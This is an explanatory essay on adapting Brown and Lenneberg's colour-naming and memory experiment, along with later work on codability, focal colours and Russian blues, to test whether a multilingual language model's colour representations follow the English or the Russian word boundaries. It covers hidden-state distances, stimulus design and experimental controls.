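# Using Brown and Lenneberg's colour-naming experiment to test whether a multilingual language model's concepts follow each language's word boundaries

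## The question and the terms it needs

English speakers call a wide range of shades "blue". Russian speakers divide the same range between two words, *goluboy* for the lighter shades and *siniy* for the darker ones, and Russian has no general word that covers both. Since the 1950s, psychologists and linguists have used such differences to ask whether the words of a language shape the categories in which its speakers think. The same question applies to a language model trained on both English and Russian text. The model might use one set of colour categories for both languages, or it might sort colours differently depending on whether the surrounding text is English or Russian.

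Brown and Lenneberg (1954), in *A study in language and cognition*, compared how easily people name colours with how well they recognise them. A researcher can test a model in a similar way, by comparing the names it gives colours with its internal states.

### Where a language changes words

A lexical boundary is the point in a range of things where a language's speakers switch from one word to another. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, located the Russian boundary with 20 squares graded from light to dark blue. Russian speakers sorted the squares into *goluboy* and *siniy*, switching on average at 8.7 on the scale of 20. English speakers sorted the same squares into "light blue" and "dark blue" and switched at 8.6. English speakers can therefore draw nearly the same boundary when asked, but they can also just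 say "blue", while Russian speakers must choose between the two words whenever they name a blue thing.

Word boundaries are also somewhat blurred. The Russian speakers' switching points had a standard deviation of 2.2 squares, so some speakers called a square *siniy* that others called *goluboy*. In *The Language of Experience*, Lenneberg and Roberts (1955) wrote that neighbouring sensation words in general are separated by a zone where speakers may use either word, and that the width of this zone is a feature of the language.

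### Linguistic relativity

Linguistic relativity, the idea that the language people speak affects how they think, is usually called the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, after the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism*, the anthropologist Harry Hoijer introduced that label in 1954, and Whorf himself presented the idea as a fact he had discovered rather than a hypothesis to test. The strong form holds that language determines thought. Taken literally, this would make some thoughts unavailable to people whose language lacks the words, and few scholars accept it. English speakers, for example, easily tell light blue from dark blue without the separate words that Greek and Russian have for them. The weak form, that language influences thought, is almost certainly true, but it is too vague to test until somebody specifies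 which feature of a language influences what.

The encyclopedia's remedy is to give a hypothesis two parts. The linguistic part names a feature that one language requires and another leaves optional. The non-linguistic part names a behaviour that this feature should affect, such as telling two shades apart. Each part needs its own evidence, because the languages may differ as described while their speakers behave alike.

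Colour became the standard test case because it suits both parts. Lenneberg and Roberts set three requirements for things whose names a researcher compares across languages: people everywhere must encounter them, languages must treat them differently, and a few scales must be enough to describe them. Justice fails the last requirement, since nobody could list the dimensions along which just acts vary. Colours can be described by hue, brightness and saturation alone, and instruments can measure a shade on those scales without anyone naming it. Lenneberg and Roberts cite an estimate that the eye can distinguish several million colours. No known colour vocabulary has more than a couple of thousand words, so every language has to group shades.

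Languages do group colours differently. According to Nautilus' *Why Red Means Red in Almost Every Language*, Karajá, a Brazilian language, has one word for yellow, green and blue, while Korean separates yellow-green (*yeondu*) from green (*chorok*). The article also describes how much languages agree, for instance on where "red" lies. Such agreement is weak evidence about the influence of words, because it could come from human eyes, which are much the same everywhere. Regions like the middle of the blues are more informative, because one language has a boundary there and another has none. Winawer and colleagues found that Russian speakers, unlike English speakers, were quicker to tell two blues apart when the blues had different Russian names. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) later re-evaluated this finding.

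### What a multilingual model holds

A language model is a program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. A multilingual model is one model trained on text in several languages, and it uses the same stored numbers, called parameters, for all of them. The languages rarely have equal shares of the training text. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) lists the shares for EuroLLM, a model built mainly for European languages. English makes up 50% of the text in the first phase of training and 32.5% in the second, while Russian makes up between 2 and 3%.

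Before the model can process a sentence, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Tokens follow spelling, which is an unreliable guide to meaning. Körner and colleagues point out that "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token although their meanings are largely unrelated.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which it recalculates at each of a series of layers. Each recalculation also uses the lists for other tokens, which in most current models are only the earlier ones. The list for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state. By the later layers, the hidden state of "blue" reflects the surrounding sentence as well as the word itself, so it differs between a weather report and a sentence about sadness. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a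 probability for every possible next token. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that several of the studies below examine, has 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers each.

Nobody can read a category off 2,048 numbers by eye, so researchers compare hidden states with one another. A common measure is cosine distance. For two hidden states u and v it is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The distance is 0 when two lists point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. It depends only on direction, not length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) are at distance 0.

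Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Take three shades of blue, A, B and C, in equal steps from light to dark. In Russian text the model gives A the state (3, 4), B the state (4, 3) and C the state (5, 0). All three have length 5. For A and B the sum of products is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so their distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. For B and C the sum is 4 × 5 + 3 × 0 = 20, so their distance is 1 − 20/25 = 0.2. If Russian speakers call A and B *goluboy* and C *siniy*, the larger of these two distances is where the Russian word changes.

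That gap alone does not show that the Russian words cause it, since the model might separate B from C for some other reason. We can test this by comparing the states in English text. Suppose A and B stay where they were, but the state of C is (4.68, 1.76). The distance from B to C then falls to 0.04, the same as from A to B, so the gap depends on the language of the surrounding text.

### A word and the representation behind it

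A model's word for a thing is its output, a string of tokens such as "blue" or "siniy". Its representation of the thing is the pattern in its hidden states while it processes that thing. The two can be separated, as Körner and colleagues showed by moving a representation from one prompt to another. They write a concept in capitals to distinguish it from its words, so MILL is "mill" in English, "molino" in Spanish and "moulin" in French. They had EuroLLM translate the word for a mill between several pairs of languages, recorded the hidden states at that word and averaged them. Then they asked the model to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, and replaced its hidden states with the averaged ones for MILL. If the model then writes "moulin", the states it received carried the meaning "mill" without tying it to any of the languages they came from. They tested 256 pairs of nouns.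 For most pairs of languages, the transplanted states produced the right word about as often as ordinary translation did, or more often.

This is good evidence that models share representations across languages, but mostly for nouns with a ready equivalent in each language. Blue is harder because no single Russian word matches it. Körner and colleagues found a similar mismatch with the French "femme", which covers both "woman" and "wife". The model translated it as "woman", but the word list had "wife", so the automatic scoring counted an error. A shared representation of MILL doesn't show what a model does when words in two languages cover different ranges.

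Words that dictionaries treat as equivalents can have different neighbours in a multilingual model. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, took the words for 196 basic concepts in 81 languages, measured how close they lay to one another within each language, and compared the resulting orderings across languages. On a scale where 0 means identical orderings and 1 means unrelated ones, the average difference between two languages was 0.91 in one model and 0.93 in another. The group of concepts that included colour words agreed somewhat better, at 0.87 and 0.92. These differences are large, but the researchers gave the models single words without context and looked only at the final layer, where several other studies find language-specific information strongest.

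### Three possible answers

A test can present a shade without a colour word, for instance as a numerical colour code, first in English text and then in Russian text. The three possible outcomes differ in where the extra gap at the *goluboy*/*siniy* boundary appears.

| Answer | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared categories | Same gaps in both languages | Same gaps in both languages |
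| Categories that follow each language | Extra gap in Russian text only | Extra gap in Russian text only |
| Shared categories, relabelled at output | Same gaps in both languages | Extra gap in Russian text only |

A model with shared categories might separate light from dark blue in both languages. It could still name colours correctly in English, since "blue" covers both. Or it might separate them in neither language, perhaps because its shared categories are really English ones (the "English pivot" hypothesis). It should then confuse *goluboy* and *siniy* when naming colours in Russian. A researcher who measured only hidden states could not tell a model with no Russian boundary from one that never learned the Russian words, so the experiment must also measure naming.

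Most research on how multilingual models process text supports relabelling at output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness (patterns of activity that researchers can match to a meaning) became active each time. The model put the result, largeness, into the language of the question only afterwards. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar sequence in Llama 3.2 1B, with language-specific early layers, language-neutral middle layers and language-specific late layers. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) finds the greatest separation between languages in layers 22 to 32 of a larger, 32-layer Llama model. The psychologist Dan Slobin has proposed a comparable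 process in people, which he calls thinking for speaking. A language directs its speakers' attention while they prepare to speak or write, and the effect soon fades afterwards.

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, dispute the idea that a model's middle layers are language-neutral. Also using Llama 3.2 1B, they took 400,000 sentences, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and computed the average hidden state for each language. At the first, eighth and sixteenth layers, 98 or 99% of sentences were closest to their own language's average. A sentence's language can therefore be recovered throughout the model. This is weaker evidence for separate categories than it may look, because a hidden state can carry the sentence's language alongside a meaning that all three languages share. If the model adds the same list of numbers to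 every Russian state, the states for all the blues move together and the straight-line distances between them don't change. Cosine distances do change, and Wang and colleagues removed the shift by subtracting each language's average before making comparisons.

*How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* gives direct evidence, from a different sort of network, that labels can reshape colour categories. Networks that learned Russian-style labels kept shades of blue further apart than networks that learned English-style labels, with average dissimilarity scores of 11.93 and 7.92. For shades of green, where the labels did not differ, the scores were 7.08 and 7.05. Each network learned only one language's labels, whereas a multilingual model has to accommodate both systems at once and could do so in any of the three ways.

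A multilingual model can also have both shared and language-specific parts. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) tested how well models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in English, Chinese or French after researchers disabled selected parameters. Disabling a small shared core worsened the predictions for all three languages, while disabling the parameters specific to one language mainly worsened the predictions for that language's native speakers.

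The closest study on colour is *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026). It compared the pattern of distances among colours across languages in six models, using a score on which 1 means identical patterns. Across the layers, the score started between 0.56 and 0.71 and ended between 0.29 and 0.56, which on its face fits relabelling at output. The middle layers fit less well. In Gemma-2-9B the score fell to 0.13 halfway through and then recovered to 0.47, the reverse of what shared middle layers would produce. The study used colour descriptions such as "dark green" and their counterparts in other languages, so the wording changed along with the language, and a low score may reflect the wording as much as the categories.

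## Brown and Lenneberg's experiment and what later studies corrected

In the early 1950s, research on people lacked the two-part hypotheses that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends. Whorf and the German philosopher Ernst Cassirer had gathered many facts about languages but never specified which behaviour should go with which feature of a language. Lenneberg and Roberts complained that, as a result, nobody could say what evidence would disprove Whorf's and Cassirer's claims. Lenneberg took up the problem in a 1953 article, *Cognition in Ethnolinguistics*, which led to the colour experiment he and Brown published in 1954.

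### Measuring language and behaviour separately

Lenneberg insisted that a researcher measure both a linguistic condition and a non-linguistic behaviour, each independently of the other. The researcher then checks whether the behaviour differs when the linguistic condition does.

Lenneberg and Roberts use speech sounds to show how a test can be circular. Linguists divide the sounds of a language into phonemes, the units that distinguish words, such as the "p" in "pat" and the "b" in "bat". Suppose somebody claims that listeners tell two sounds apart more easily when the sounds belong to different phonemes. Linguists usually decide where one phoneme ends partly by noting which sounds speakers can tell apart, so a test within one language would compare the listeners' hearing with itself. The claim would pass whether or not phonemes affect hearing. The same would happen if a researcher placed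 the boundary between two colour words wherever shades looked most different, and then reported that shades look most different at the boundary.

Once the two measures are independent, a researcher can relate them within one language or between languages. Within one language, the linguistic measure varies from colour to colour because some colours have better names than others. A researcher who repeats a within-language study in a second language should compare the strength of the relationship in each, since raw scores are hard to compare across languages. For example, a three-syllable colour name may be long for one language and ordinary for another.

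### The 1954 experiment

Brown and Lenneberg studied only English. Their linguistic variable was codability, which Lenneberg and Roberts define as how efficiently speakers can transmit a colour in a given language. Codability is high when a colour has its own word that everyone knows, because a listener can then identify the colour the speaker meant, and low when the colour has no agreed name.

The colours came from the Munsell collection, a standard set of painted samples. It specifies each sample by hue (a hundred steps), brightness (ten levels) and saturation, or purity of colour (up to twenty degrees). In 1953 Lenneberg listed eleven codable colours and eleven that were not. The first list included a light, strong yellow (5 Y 8/12), and the second included a darker, duller and slightly greener one (7.5 Y 6/8).

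English speakers named the colours, and the researchers counted how often different people gave a colour the same name. Lenneberg and Roberts advise showing people the whole set before they name anything, because people may call a sample "red" when there are only three colours to distinguish but "dusty rose" in a larger set.

Other people then took the recognition test. According to the 1953 article, written while the research was under way, they saw four colours at a time for two seconds. Thirty seconds later, they had to find the same colours on a chart of 120. Every colour on the chart had a number, so nobody had to use a colour name in this test, whereas the codability scores came from naming alone.

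Colours that English speakers could name more accurately were also easier to recognise, and Lenneberg and Roberts write that the results fully supported the hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that people both recognise and name colours better when they see them more often. Lenneberg tried to answer this in advance by inviting readers to name the colours around them. He expected them to find that colours with good names were much rarer than colours without, but he based this on impression and had no counts.

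The experiment tested memory, not perception. People chose a sample after the original had been removed, so a good name might have helped them remember a colour even if it looked the same to them as to anyone else. Lucy and Shweder (1979), in *Whorf and His Critics*, quote Brown's later account, in which a person names the colour, rehearses the name and then looks for the sample that best fits it. Brown thought names could serve this purpose because they "are responsive to volition in a way that images are not". *Color categories and color appearance* lists the 1954 result among effects on remembered colours, separately from studies that reduce the need to remember.

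An experiment on English speakers alone cannot show that languages make people think differently. Brown therefore supposed that speakers of every language best remember the colours that are codable in their language, and that languages differ in which colours are codable. If both are true, speakers of different languages will remember different colours best.

### Yellow and orange in Zuni

In 1953, Lenneberg and Roberts extended the research to Zuni, a language spoken in New Mexico. They compared 12 Zuni speakers with 24 English-speaking students. To map each language's colour categories, they laid transparent sheets over charts of Munsell colours and read out one colour word at a time. The speaker outlined every sample the word applied to and marked the most typical one.

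Most English and Zuni colour categories had an equivalent in the other language. The exception was a Zuni category that covered both yellow and orange, which English separates sharply. American participants recognised the best examples of yellow and orange more reliably than any other colours. None of the monolingual Zuni speakers recognised either colour correctly.

This is what the hypothesis predicts, but the evidence is weak. Only four of the Zuni participants were monolingual, and all four were very old, while the Americans were students. Age may have impaired the older participants' memory for colours in general. Lenneberg and Roberts call the sample unsatisfactory and say the difference between the groups makes statistical comparison difficult.

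Zuni speakers could also express the difference between orange and yellow. The researchers' list of 52 Zuni colour expressions includes one for orange that means "like the orange" and one for light yellow that means "like corn pollen". Zuni lacked only a pair of short, widely shared words that divided the range.

The other eight Zuni participants knew varying amounts of English, and they are the closest human parallel in this study to a multilingual model. Their colour categories appeared to be in transition between those of the monolingual Zuni speakers and those of the English speakers. Learning English may have changed how they used Zuni colour words, although they may also have been younger than the monolingual group. This finding concerns naming, and Lenneberg and Roberts do not say whether the bilingual speakers also remembered yellow and orange better, which would be needed to show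 an effect on thought.

### Names that pick out a colour

When later researchers repeated the English experiment with the Farnsworth-Munsell colours, a set of weakly saturated samples, codability predicted memory poorly. Lantz and Stefflre, whose 1964 study Lucy and Shweder summarise, suspected that the measure of codability was at fault. Agreement between namers shows that people use the same word for a colour, but that word may fit the neighbouring colours equally well.

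They measured communication accuracy instead of agreement. One person describes a colour, and the score depends on how often other people can pick it out from the description. They reasoned that remembering a colour resembles sending a message to one's future self. Lenneberg and Roberts had proposed nearly the same test nine years earlier, in which two people have copies of the same chart and may exchange only colour words.

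Lantz and Stefflre used both sets of colours and varied how many colours people had to remember and for how long. The table gives the correlation between each naming measure and recognition. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Colours | Naming measure | One colour, 5-second wait | Four colours, 5-second wait | Four colours, 30-second wait |
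|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Lenneberg's | Communication accuracy | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Brown and Lenneberg's | Agreement between namers | −0.02 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Brown and Lenneberg's | Brevity of the name | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Farnsworth-Munsell | Communication accuracy | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Farnsworth-Munsell | Agreement between namers | −0.18 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Farnsworth-Munsell | Brevity of the name | −0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

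With Brown and Lenneberg's own colours, naming agreement had no relationship to memory when people remembered one colour for five seconds, and a moderate one when there were four. Communication accuracy predicted memory better in every case. When Lantz and Stefflre controlled for it, the correlations of agreement and brevity with memory fell from 0.40 and 0.42 to 0.06 and 0.07. Memory therefore depends less on whether people use the same name for a colour than on whether the name distinguishes it from other colours.

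Stefflre, Castillo Vales and Morley then ran the test in Mexican Spanish and Yucatec Maya. In both languages, speakers tended to remember the colours they communicated accurately, with a correlation of 0.58 in Spanish. Scores in one language were almost unrelated to scores in the other, with correlations of 0.11 for communication accuracy and 0.06 for memory. The two groups found the same colours hardest to communicate but different colours easiest. Of the studies from this period, this one comes closest to confirming Brown's law, because communication accuracy and memory were related within each language even though the colours that scored well differed between them.

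Communication accuracy also has a weakness, which the next round of studies focused on. The communication test and the memory test both end with somebody picking a sample from an array. A colour that closely resembles its neighbours will be hard to find in both tests, so the scores will correlate even if nobody uses words to remember.

### Focal colours and the Dani

In 1969 Berlin and Kay argued in *Basic Color Terms* that the best examples of basic colour words such as "red" and "yellow", which they called focal colours, are nearly the same in most languages. The psychologist Eleanor Heider proposed in 1972 that focal colours stand out to human vision, which makes them easier to remember and to name. On this view, codability and memory are correlated because they share a cause, not because language affects memory.

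Heider first showed that speakers of 23 languages, one for each language, used shorter names for focal colours and named them faster than other colours. She then tested the memory of Americans and of the Dani of New Guinea, whose language has only two basic colour words. Each person saw a colour for five seconds and, thirty seconds later, looked for it among 160 samples. Americans found 66% of the focal colours and 36% of the others. The Dani did worse, at 26% and 7%, but they too remembered the focal colours better. Heider concluded that differences in language don't change memory for colour, and Brown gave up his original hypothesis.

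Lucy and Shweder found two weaknesses in the inference before they ran any experiment. A count of basic colour words is a poor measure of what speakers can say, since English speakers also use "olive", "salmon" and "lemon", which are not basic colour words. Heider had also never tested whether memory and codability were still related after controlling for how focal the colours were.

They then examined the array of 160 samples. Eighteen students had to find a colour in it while a sample of that colour stayed in view, so memory played no part. The students found 78.4% of the focal colours but only 64.5% of the others, which had closer lookalikes in the array, and they found the focal ones faster. Part of Heider's effect would therefore have appeared even if people had remembered every colour perfectly.

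To remove this advantage, Lucy and Shweder discarded the samples that people most often chose by mistake and put the rest in random order. In the first attempt, people still found 91.3% of the focal colours and 73.9% of the others, so rearranging the colours was not enough. After a second round of removals left 120 samples, people found 89.4% of the focal colours and 82.2% of the others, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

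When 24 new participants took Heider's memory test with this array, they recognised 62.5% of the focal colours and 53.7% of the non-focal ones, a difference that was also not significant. On Heider's scale of eight colours, these scores are 5.00 and 4.30, compared with 5.25 and 2.87 for her American participants. Most of the change came from better scores for non-focal colours. The array's remaining bias favoured focal colours, which makes it harder to attribute their small lead to memory. After a thirty-minute delay, focal colours still led by 58.3% to 41.6%, a difference that was significant when the researchers compared people but not when they compared colours.

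Lucy and Shweder next tested language on the same 120 samples by having one student in each of 22 pairs describe a colour for the other to find. Communication accuracy correlated with memory at 0.54 to 0.58, and the correlation barely changed after they controlled for how easily people could find each colour in plain view. This largely answers the concern that the two tests correlate only because they use the same array.

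A further test removed more of the overlap. Twenty-nine students described the colours in at most three words without knowing which other colours the array contained. The researchers gave the descriptions that several students had used to ten other students, who picked the right sample 34% of the time. A colour's success rate correlated with memory at 0.59 for the short delay and 0.63 for the long one. When Lucy and Shweder controlled for these language measures, focality predicted almost nothing.

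Agreement between namers, the measure used in the 1954 experiment, did not correlate significantly with memory (−0.20 and −0.12). Two samples show why. People agreed that one focal sample was "pink", but several others were pink too, so only one of the ten later students found the right sample from that word. That focal sample had the second-worst score for short-term memory. A non-focal sample that people called "flesh" or "peach" had few others like it that fitted those names, and it was the best remembered after thirty minutes.

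Participants' comments explain some of this. Many stored a basic word, such as "green", and added a detail, such as "pea-soup green but a little lighter". Those who forgot the basic word had no idea where in the array to look. But two people who said they used only images were among the most accurate.

Agrillo and Roberson (2009) returned most directly to the 1954 question in *Colour language and colour cognition*. They compared the best examples of English's eight basic chromatic colours with peripheral ones in different arrays. People communicated the best examples faster, more accurately and in fewer words whatever the array. But they did not recognise those colours any better in a randomised array, which Agrillo and Roberson consider closer to real scenes, so good names do not always improve memory. This does not outright contradict Lucy and Shweder's correlations, because a link between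 the names and memory of individual colours can disappear when two groups of colours are compared. One array or one averaged result is therefore not enough to settle whether good names help memory.

### Russian blues

All these experiments include a delay during which a person can silently name the colour. Winawer and colleagues removed the delay in their 2007 study by keeping every colour in view. They tested 26 native Russian speakers and 24 native English speakers in the Boston area. On each trial, a person saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the lower two matched it. The non-matching square was either two steps away on the study's scale of 20 blues (a near comparison) or four steps away (a far comparison).

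Each person completed 136 trials with no second task, 136 while silently rehearsing a string of digits, and 136 while doing a spatial task. After these trials, a sorting task located each person's own boundary. With no second task, the Russian speakers had an advantage at the boundary on near comparisons. This advantage disappeared while they rehearsed digits but remained during the spatial task.

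Winawer and colleagues concluded that language affects the decision while people are making it. If speaking Russian had permanently changed how people see blue, remembering a few digits should not have removed the effect. The study goes further than Brown and Lenneberg's because memory for an absent colour cannot explain its result, but it does not show that the blues looked different to Russian speakers.

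The reaction times may also have another explanation. In *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes point out that the original analysis pooled several pairs of blues, with only 12 trials per person across the boundary and 24 within the categories. People do not necessarily distinguish colours equally fast when the colours are equal steps apart on a colour scale, because how easily they notice a difference depends on how far the colours already are from the background. The paper gives the example of two dark blues with luminances (amounts of light) of 6 and 10, and two light blues of 38 and 42, on a background of 43. Both pairs differ by 4. The nearer dark blue is 33 from the background, and 4/33 is 0.12, which is near the limit of what people can detect. The nearer light blue is only 1 from the background, and 4/1 is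 4, well above that limit.

Russian speakers in the 2007 study were also about 180 milliseconds slower overall, and slow responders tend to show larger differences between conditions. They may have been especially slow on dark pairs, which fell within the *siniy* category, and so seemed fast at the boundary by comparison. This would explain the difference between the two groups, but it explains less easily why rehearsing digits removed the advantage at the boundary and the spatial task did not.

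In their first experiment, Martinovic and colleagues tested 17 Russian speakers and 18 English-speaking controls on 15 of the original 20 blues, with more trials for each pair. In the second, Russian speakers compared colours across the *goluboy*/*siniy* boundary and across the boundary between *goluboy* and green. They responded faster across the boundary with green but not across the one between the two blues, so the method could detect a boundary effect. The comparison isn't perfect, because the light blue and green samples differed in hue, while the two blues differed mainly in lightness.

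The naming results were more mixed. Russian speakers switched more sharply between *goluboy* and *siniy* than English speakers did between light and dark blue, so the Russian words mark a clearer division. But where Russian speakers put the boundary depended on which shades the researchers showed them. It moved towards the lighter end when they saw more light shades and towards the darker end when they saw more dark ones. The boundary with green did not move.

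The new result weakens the 2007 finding but does not overturn it. Martinovic and colleagues could not display the lightest four blues or the darkest one. Their Russian speakers were students in Aberdeen who had all learned a second language by the age of seven, most often Estonian, and some of the controls had a first language other than English. Winawer's Russian speakers had learned English between the ages of 7 and 21. If a second language shifts colour categories, as the Zuni results suggest, the two Russian-speaking groups may have differed in the categories being tested.

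Other studies that Martinovic and colleagues review point to a limited effect. Several found that people are no better at detecting small differences at a category boundary than elsewhere, although they sometimes respond faster there when the difference is easy to see. Koreans, for example, had no lower threshold at the boundaries around *cheongnok*, a colour between green and blue, but they distinguished larger differences faster there. Winawer and Witthoft (2020), who both worked on the Russian study, describe the evidence on colour terms as mixed.

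### Requirements for a modern version

A new version has to separate the test of categories from the naming test more strictly than Lenneberg did. The test of categories should use colours without colour words, and the naming test should use different trials, run afterwards or on a separate copy of the model. If a model names a shade just before a researcher measures its internal state, that state may contain the name. The naming test should also record whether a name identifies the right colour among its neighbours, since a model could call ten shades "pink" every time.

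The experiment needs a baseline that does not depend on the word boundary. People can provide one by searching for a colour that stays in view, and a model can provide one by processing the same samples in a language that has no boundary there. The experiment should report results for every pair of colours, so that one unusually difficult pair is not mistaken for a category effect. Each shade should also appear equally often, because uneven frequencies may move the boundary.

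A null result is hard to interpret unless the method has also been tested on a boundary it should detect. English and Russian both distinguish blue from green, so that boundary can serve as a check for both languages. If the method detects no effect there, we can learn little about Russian from a null result between *goluboy* and *siniy*.

The groups should differ in language and in as little else as possible. This is hard to arrange with people, as the ages of the monolingual Zuni speakers and the slower responses of the Russian speakers show. Researchers who train their own models can build two that differ only in the languages of their training text.

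Finally, a correlation between names and categories doesn't show that the names have any effect. Rehearsing digits was informative because it interfered with the use of words, while the spatial task was similarly demanding but didn't involve words. A researcher who disrupts a model's colour words needs to compare the result with an equally large disruption of something unrelated. Otherwise, a change in the model's behaviour might only be an effect of general damage.

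## Which part of the model plays which part in the experiment

Brown and Lenneberg needed speakers, a language, colour samples, a naming test and a recognition test. A language model has a counterpart for each of these, although none is an exact match.

| With people | With a language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker | A trained model | A model gives the same hidden states each time it processes the same prompt, so researchers vary the prompts instead of recruiting more speakers |
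| The speaker's language | The language of the text before the colour, or of the training text | Researchers can switch a multilingual model's language context from one prompt to the next |
| A colour chip | A colour code or an image patch | The model must have learned which colour a code stands for |
| The naming test | A prompt that stops where the colour's name should come | The model gives a probability for every possible name |
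| The recognition test | Distances between the hidden states of unnamed colours | Memory plays no part, and the model makes no choice |
| Speakers of another language | The same model in another language context, or another model | Two separate models may differ in much more than language |

The recognition test changes most. In 1954 it tested people's memory for colours, but a text-only model that has to find the colour code #4A7FC1 in a list still has the code in its input and can copy it character by character. It could score perfectly without having learned that the code stands for a blue. Distances between hidden states avoid this problem because they measure how far apart the model places two colours, whether or not it can copy their codes. A separate test is needed to find out whether the model uses those distances for anything.

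### Why colour words cannot be the stimuli

A person can look at a painted chip without reading a word, but a text-only model must be given the colour as text. The obvious way to do that is to name the colour, which would spoil the test.

A researcher might record the hidden states for *goluboy* and *siniy*, then for "light blue" and "dark blue", and find that the Russian pair lies further apart. Categories that follow the Russian boundary would produce this result, but so could a model with the same colour categories in both languages, because the English phrases share the word "blue" and the Russian names have no word in common. The test uses the same words to define the categories and to measure them, which is the circularity that Lenneberg and Roberts warned against.

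The wording of a description affects the result even within one language. Loyola and colleagues compared the distances among English colour descriptions in each model with the distances in CIE-LAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. In Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", reached an agreement score of 0.36 at the best layer, while descriptions without one, such as "dull teal", reached 0.09. The other text-only models had similar gaps. If Russian speakers used basic colour words more often than English speakers, the two languages would seem to have different colour categories for that reason alone. One of the six models, PaliGemma2, can process images, but the researchers gave it descriptions too.

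The stimulus has to be the same in every language condition and contain no colour word, but the model must still be able to identify the colour from it. The language context has to come before the stimulus, because in most current models a Russian sentence placed after a colour code cannot affect the code's hidden state.

### Colour codes and image patches

An RGB code gives the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour, each from 0 to 255. Orange, for example, is (255, 165, 0). The code is the same in a Russian sentence as in an English one, so it meets the first two requirements. It is less certain that the model connects the code with the colour.

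*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment that gave a model colour codes with their names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had paired codes and names at random. The scoring was strict, since "wine" counted as wrong when the expected answer was "dark red". Newer models may do much better, and researchers can check this by running the naming test on the model they use.

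The researchers also gave the model a rotated version, in which they systematically reassigned the names but kept the relations among the colours the same. The model did just as well, with 36%, so it could learn an unfamiliar colour system from examples in the prompt. A prompt for the test of categories should therefore include no examples that pair codes with names, because a few Russian ones might teach the model the boundary the researcher is looking for.

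Codes are also linked to English, because they often appear in the formatting instructions of web pages, which use English colour names such as "navy" whatever the language of the page. This could pull a code towards English categories in any language context and make the model's categories look more alike across languages than they are.

An image patch, such as a plain blue square, is closer to a painted chip than a numeric colour code is, because it contains no digits to decode. Models that process both images and text cut an image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers and process these lists along with the text tokens. A patch can still call up a word inside the model. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave the model LLaVA images of pure red, green, blue and black. In some middle layers, the word in the vocabulary closest to a patch's hidden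 state was the English name of its colour more than 20% of the time.

People may also silently name a chip while they look at it. If the stimulus is identical in both languages, an internal name doesn't invalidate the comparison, because any difference has to come from the context. But it does affect where a researcher should measure the model's hidden state. At the end of "this colour is called", the model is about to write a name, and its hidden state will reflect that name. In a sentence about how much a box of that colour weighs, the next word is not a colour name, so the hidden state at the colour is less likely to contain one.

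Patches should be plain squares rather than pictures of objects, because *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models gave identical colours different names depending on the object. It also found that the choice of language model affected the names independently of the image-processing part. Colour naming strongly favoured English and Chinese, so a researcher working in Russian would have to check the Russian names first. A boundary that appears with both codes and patches would be more convincing than one that appears with only one of them, because they have different weaknesses.

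### One multilingual model or several models

A researcher can run one multilingual model on Russian text and on English text, which resembles testing a bilingual person in both languages. The parameters are the same in both cases, so any difference between the results must come from the context. The hidden states also lie in the same space, so the researcher can compare them directly.

Russian and English prompts also differ in script, length and word order, and the model may know less Russian. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Under the Shadow of Babel*, gave a small Qwen model 400 chains of cause and effect, each in Chinese and English. The model gave more weight to subjects and to opening words like "once" in Chinese, and to verbs in English. When it reasoned correctly, though, its hidden states were very similar in both languages. The language of a prompt can therefore change how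 a model processes a sentence without changing what it represents. If Russian text spread all the colours further apart, including pairs that no boundary separates, this would not be a category effect.

Tatar-Russian bilinguals suggest what to expect from a multilingual model, because in one study they did not simply carry the blues of one language over to the other. Tatar has one basic word for blue, *zängär*, and most Tatar speakers in Tatarstan, a republic within Russia, are also fluent in Russian. Thirty-eight young people recruited at universities in Kazan listed as many colours as they could in each language. All of them used Tatar more than half the time. In Tatar, 84% listed *zängär* and only 16% listed *kük*, a word for light blue. In Russian, 76% listed *siniy* and 55% listed *goluboy*.

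The Tatar group also differed from 17 people in the same region who mostly used Russian, of whom 100% listed *siniy* and 94% listed *goluboy*. One explanation is that Tatar interferes with the speakers' Russian colour words. Another is that the Tatar group wrote shorter lists, with a median of 10 Russian terms against 14, so any particular word was less likely to appear. The task asked only which words came to mind, so it cannot show where either group would put the boundary on a range of blues.

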